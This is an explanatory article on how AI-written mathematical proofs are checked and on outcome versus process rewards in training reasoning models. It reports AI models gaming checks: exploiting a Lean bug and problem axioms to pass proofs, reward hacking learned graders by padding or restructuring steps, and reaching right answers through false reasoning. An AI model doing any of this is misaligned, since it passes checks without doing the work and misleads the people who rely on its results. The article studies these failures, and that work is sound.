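A proof can also pass because someone has assumed what it was supposed to prove. Lean lets an author declare an axiom, a statement accepted without proof. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and later results can still use the unproved statement.

Both are easy to detect, because one Lean command lists every axiom behind a theorem. For the Riemann proof, Rubinstein's list contained only the three standard axioms of Lean's logic. Test designers have been less careful, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues flagged 199 uses of axioms or placeholders in ProverBench, a set of 325 problems. If a problem's own statement is among the axioms, a model can "prove" the statement by citing that axiom.

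Older versions of Lean had a bug that let one tactic report success without the kernel having checked the proof. At least three of the solutions claimed for the AI model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed.

### Correct but not understood

The Riemann proof is also very hard to read. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge said he couldn't produce anything readable and that most of the original was probably unnecessary. Rubinstein began writing a guide with AI's help. Its second draft has 265 pages and still assumes thirteen hypotheses without proof, because it doesn't yet explain the parts of the Lean proof that establish them.

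The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute called Anthropic's proof historic but withheld the money because its rules also require mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it.

People don't need to understand the proof to trust the result. The Riemann proof covers every zero of the zeta function, including those that no computer had checked, unlike a heuristic that has worked only on old cases. Understanding matters for questions that the statement doesn't answer, such as whether the same ideas would solve other problems. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) calls understanding "the goal" and looks forward to learning more about the proof.

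The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, has started asking authors to show that they understand their papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them, and that the organizers worried about talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions.

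STOC 2027 requires each paper to have a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the main ideas and difficulties. Authors can use AI for the research and the slides, but a person has to give the talk and appear on screen. Reviewers still judge mainly the paper, and the video can't make up for a proof missing from it. But STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper because of a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

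A video is imperfect evidence of understanding. An author could rehearse an explanation that an AI model wrote, and reviewers can't ask a recording follow-up questions. An author who understands the work may also explain it badly. STOC describes its new rules as experiments, and reviewers won't announce their decisions until February 2027.

The organizers also limited each author to five papers and made submissions public, with the authors' names. They had received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules. The STOC list shows 1,665 papers.

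### Questions with no formal statement

Some properties of software can also be formally proved. According to Lean's website, Amazon's cloud business uses Lean to prove security properties of Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. The proofs cover a model of Cedar written in Lean. To check that the software customers use behaves like the model, engineers run both on the same inputs and compare the results. This comparison grades only outcomes, so it could miss a difference that none of the inputs reveals.

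Programmers also have to decide what to prove. For a file compressor, they might prove that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged satisfies this, but it doesn't save any space.

Most questions in physics, medicine and policy can't be settled by proving a formal statement. Lean could check that adding mass to a spring lowers its frequency, given the usual equations. It couldn't check that a mute on a violin bridge acts mainly as added mass, because that is a fact about violins. It could check the statistics in a drug trial, but not whether the patients took their tablets. It could check how much a tax would raise under an economist's model of how people respond, but not whether people would respond that way or whether the tax would be fair.

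## When the grade is used to train the model

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward depends on the quality of the steps. A proof checker can supply the reward when a problem is stated formally. For most other questions, the developer has to use an answer key or a grader that can misjudge the reasoning.

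If a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 once by dividing the top and bottom by 16 and once by crossing out the 6s, both attempts get the same outcome reward. Training then makes both methods more common. Sound reasoning may still become more common than unsound reasoning, because it is right, and so rewarded, more often.

### Which method wins

In the simplest kind of training, a developer collects a model's right answers and retrains the model to produce more solutions like them. As before, s is the share of attempts that reason soundly, and p and g are the chances that sound and unsound attempts give the right answer. The odds of sound reasoning are s/(1 − s) among all attempts and, by Bayes' rule, p/g times that among the right answers. If the retrained model reproduces the mix of sound and unsound reasoning found in those right answers, each round of training multiplies the odds by p/g.

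With s = 0.3, p = 0.9 and g = 0.4, the share of sound attempts rises from 30 percent to 49, 68 and 83 percent over three rounds. If a shortcut works as often as sound reasoning, the share never changes. If the model never reasons soundly about a problem, all its right answers come from shortcuts, so training can only strengthen the shortcuts.

The calculation assumes that g stays constant, but training also favors the shortcuts that work most often. Suppose g is 0.4 because half the unsound attempts use a shortcut that works 80 percent of the time and the other half use one that never works. After one round, only the working shortcut remains, so g doubles to 0.8. The share of sound attempts still rises to 49 percent in the first round, but it reaches only 52 and 55 percent in the next two.

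### Two early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues trained one model to imitate human-written solutions to GSM8K problems, which is a form of process feedback. They trained another on its own solutions that reached the right answer. The two models gave wrong answers about equally often (22.3 and 23.5 percent of the time), but the second model's right answers more often had a faulty step (19.8 percent, compared with 11.4 percent for the first).

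In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses every 2 days. The outcome-trained model correctly found 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by 2 to get 12. Because the answer is right, the reward did not discourage such false statements.

Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models, which score solutions. One kind was trained only on whether each solution's final answer was right. Its scores agreed with human judgements of the steps 85 percent of the time, but with the answer-based labels it was trained on only 77 percent. The researchers suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. When they rewarded a model for high scores from this reward model instead of for right answers, the share of right answers with faulty steps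 fell from 12.4 to 5.5 percent. The share was 3.8 percent for their best model trained with a process reward.

The paper's headline result is a larger fall, from 14.0 to 3.4 percent, but that compares another research group's model with the best new one. The new model started from human-written solutions, but its reward model had learned only from final answers, so the fall isn't purely an effect of process feedback. The small differences also mean little, because the 3.4 percent is an average of estimates ranging from 0 to 6.8 percent, depending on whether one rater or two had to find the fault.

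In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder competition problems and far more feedback, about 800,000 human labels for individual steps. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to choose among many solutions from a model built on GPT-4. The chosen solution had the right answer on 78.2 percent of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from newer mathematics and science exams, the chosen solution was right 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent when the reward model was trained on final answers.

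Those two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained smaller reward models on the same solutions, using the large reward model instead of humans to label them. Step labels worked best, followed by labels that marked a whole solution as good or bad, then labels based on the final answer. Part of the benefit comes from catching false positives, since the large model could mark down some of them and an answer key can't. The rest comes from showing where the error is, because most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere and a label that only marks a solution as wrong adds little information.

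Lightman and colleagues think that Uesato's team found similar rates of wrong answers because it had too few step labels. But Lightman's team did not use the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, and they counted a chosen solution as a success if its answer was right. They showed that a reward model trained on step labels is better at choosing solutions with right answers, but they did not test whether a process reward teaches a model to reason soundly.

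### DeepSeek's two approaches

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero, a model trained with outcome rewards, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME during training. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives, although no reward required this. The solutions also mixed languages and were hard to read. When DeepSeek rewarded a later model for keeping to one language, the reasoning became more readable but performance dropped slightly.

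DeepSeek avoided both kinds of reward model for reasoning problems because it had found that large-scale training leads to reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the task well. Retraining the reward models to keep up would also have been expensive. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the company had tried process reward models early on but dropped them because of reward hacking and because it was hard to define a single step in general reasoning or judge whether a step was correct.

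But answer keys do not work for proofs, so in 2025 Shao and colleagues returned to grading the reasoning for DeepSeekMath-V2. They trained a verifier to score proofs as experts did: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for a fatally flawed one. This was also a kind of outcome reward, because the verifier could earn full marks for scoring a bad proof correctly even if it invented the flaw. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws were real. By that model's ratings, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

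The model that wrote the proofs also had to assess them. Its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus up to 0.24 for an accurate assessment. The model could therefore earn 0.24 for a failed proof if it admitted the failure and described it correctly, but nothing if it presented the proof as complete. As the proofs improved, the researchers retrained the verifier on new proofs that were hard to judge.

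DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. Human experts marked these proofs, so the model had learned more than how to get high scores from its verifier. But it searched through many candidate proofs and checked each one up to 64 times, so the results don't show how much the training reward contributed.

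### The case for outcome rewards

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding answers is usually enough to favour sound reasoning. They analyse the method DeepSeek used, in which a model writes a group of solutions to the same problem. Each solution's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation σ. Training makes solutions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. In a large group, the average scores are

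sound: (1 − s)(p − g)/σ

unsound: −s(p − g)/σ.

With s = 0.3, p = 0.9 and g = 0.4, 55 percent of the answers are right. Every right answer scores about +0.90 and every wrong one about −1.11, whatever the reasoning. A right answer reached by unsound reasoning is therefore reinforced as much as one reached by sound reasoning. But unsound solutions are wrong more often, so they average −0.30, while sound ones average +0.70.

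The result requires p to be greater than g. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this condition can fail if a bias from the model's earlier training happens to produce the right answer. Another difficulty is that a model's attempt at a sound argument may not succeed. If a full derivation of a hard problem succeeds 20 percent of the time and a remembered answer is right 40 percent of the time, an outcome reward favours recalling the answer, even though every successful derivation is right.

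The group must also contain both right and wrong answers. If all the answers are right, every score is zero and the reward no longer corrects the reasoning. Something like this happened when Wen and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model. The share of its right answers with sound reasoning rose from the start, but after 180 steps, when the model was getting nearly all the easier training questions right, a substantial fraction of those solutions still had flawed reasoning.

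Wen and colleagues also tested an earlier claim by Yue and colleagues that this kind of training only makes a model's existing solutions more frequent. Yue and colleagues based the claim on their finding that untrained models catch up if they get enough tries. Wen and colleagues counted a try as successful only if the answer was correct and an AI judge accepted the reasoning. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the untrained one on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, even with 1,024 tries. The advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems, and there was none on a set with many physics questions.

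A theoretical result also supports outcome rewards. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that learning from final answers alone doesn't need vastly more data than learning from each step, provided the data covers the possibilities well enough. The extra data needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of steps, even though the number of possible solutions grows much faster (two options at each of 20 steps give about a million). They conclude that if process feedback works better in practice, the training algorithms are probably the reason.

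They also prove that a developer who can check outcomes can use them to construct an ideal process reward, which scores each step by how much it raises a model's chance of success. If 30 percent of attempts to finish a solution succeed before a certain step and 60 percent succeed after it, the step scores 0.3. This reward is ideal for getting right answers, but it would also give a high score to the invalid step of crossing out the 6s in 16/64, because that leads straight to the correct answer, 1/4.

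### Learning to find errors from right and wrong answers

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, make the same objection to scoring steps by where they lead. They instead trained a grader that reads a solution, reasons about it, marks each step as valid or invalid, and then decides whether the whole solution is correct. Its reward depends only on that final decision, but checking the steps should help it decide.

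The researchers derive a minimum for how much the grader's reasoning must reveal about the steps, measured in bits:

information about the steps ≥ U − E − L.

Here U is the uncertainty about the verdict before the grader starts reasoning, and E is the uncertainty that corresponds to the grader's error rate. L is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew which steps were valid. If U is 1 bit, as for a fair coin toss, and the grader is wrong 10 percent of the time, E is about 0.47 bits. If L is 0.1 bits, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits of information about the steps.

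Training on about 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, which tests finding the first error in a solution. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had no special training for this, scored about 79. The gain was smaller on tasks where an AI agent uses tools, with the model's accuracy at finding the first mistake rising from 43.7 to 49.1 percent. Fan and colleagues expect weaker results when the steps only loosely determine success, which makes L larger.

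False positives also make L larger. If the labels come from an answer key, a grader loses its reward when it correctly rejects an unsound solution that has the right answer. The method therefore depends on such solutions being uncommon in the training data.

### Rewarding the reasoning

Mang and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each training problem, and a small reward model learned to score solutions from 0 to 10 against it. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same problems, once with this process reward and once with an outcome reward. They tested both versions on the 2024 AIME with 1,024 tries at each problem:

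| | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with at least one right answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Problems with at least one right answer and accepted reasoning | 26.7% | 62.6% |

Across all the test sets, miracle steps fell by 71 percent, from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute this increase to longer solutions, which have more places for small mistakes.

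Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the reasoning in the test, so the process-trained model might have learned to write what Gemini tends to accept. The researchers compared Gemini's grades with those of human markers and found no bias towards the process-trained model. They could not tell how much of the gain came from the marking schemes and how much from Gemini's own ability. Among the solutions to which the reward model gave full marks, 17.6 percent were false positives.

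These results are compatible with those of Wen and colleagues, who compared models with and without outcome training. An outcome reward can improve a model's reasoning even if a good process reward improves it more.

A much smaller model gave a more mixed result. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched calculations in a reference solution. They measured accuracy on 1,319 questions and the validity of the reasoning on 45:

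| Reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | Not reported |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |

The process reward alone produced the most right answers but the least valid reasoning, although the paper's abstract reports that it led to more valid steps. The gap between 22 and 40 percent (10 solutions against 18) could be due to chance, but the gap between 22 and 60 percent is too large for that. Palandye and colleagues report that the process-only model often matched the numbers in a reference solution while contradicting itself between them.

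### Learning to please the grader

For a process reward, the equivalent of the guess rate is the chance that the grader accepts unsound reasoning. Suppose it accepts 80 percent of sound solutions and 50 percent of unsound ones. A round of training then multiplies the odds of sound reasoning by 1.6. But training also favours whichever kinds of unsound reasoning the grader accepts, so the 50 percent will tend to rise. An answer key doesn't have this weakness, because persuasive writing can't make a wrong answer match the key. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes this criticism of learned reward models that judge steps.

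In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the process reward kept rising during training while the agent's real success rate peaked and then fell. Using several reward models trained on different data did not solve the problem, because all their scores kept rising. *PAPO* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a process reward alone. After 1,000 steps, it answered only 2.4 percent of a set of olympiad problems correctly. Its answers to harder problems were two to three times as long as those of an outcome-trained model, and they drifted off topic.

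How a grader combines its scores affects what a model learns. If the reward is the share of valid steps, a solution with one bad step out of five gets 80 percent, but adding 15 trivial true statements raises that to 95 percent. If the grader instead multiplies the probabilities that each step is correct, ten steps at 95 percent each score only about 60 percent, so a model scores higher by putting everything into one step. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports a model that wrote a single enormous step, though the cause was how the training compared solutions with different numbers of steps. Other models wrote out their thinking without solving the problem, or produced text with no real steps.

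*Stop Summation* addressed the problem by adding a reward for right answers. If the answer key and the process grader make independent mistakes, their effects on the odds of sound reasoning multiply. With p = 0.9 and g = 0.4, the answer key multiplies those odds by 2.25, which combines with the process grader's factor of 1.6 to give 3.6. The balance between the rewards still matters. When the researchers doubled the weight of the process reward, training collapsed after 365 steps despite the answer checks.

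Another remedy is to replace the learned grader with a program wherever possible. The method in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* builds solutions from operations with declared input and output types, and a program checks each step against those types. A model can't pass such a check through persuasive wording. But checking that an average is a number wouldn't reveal that the model had averaged the wrong column.
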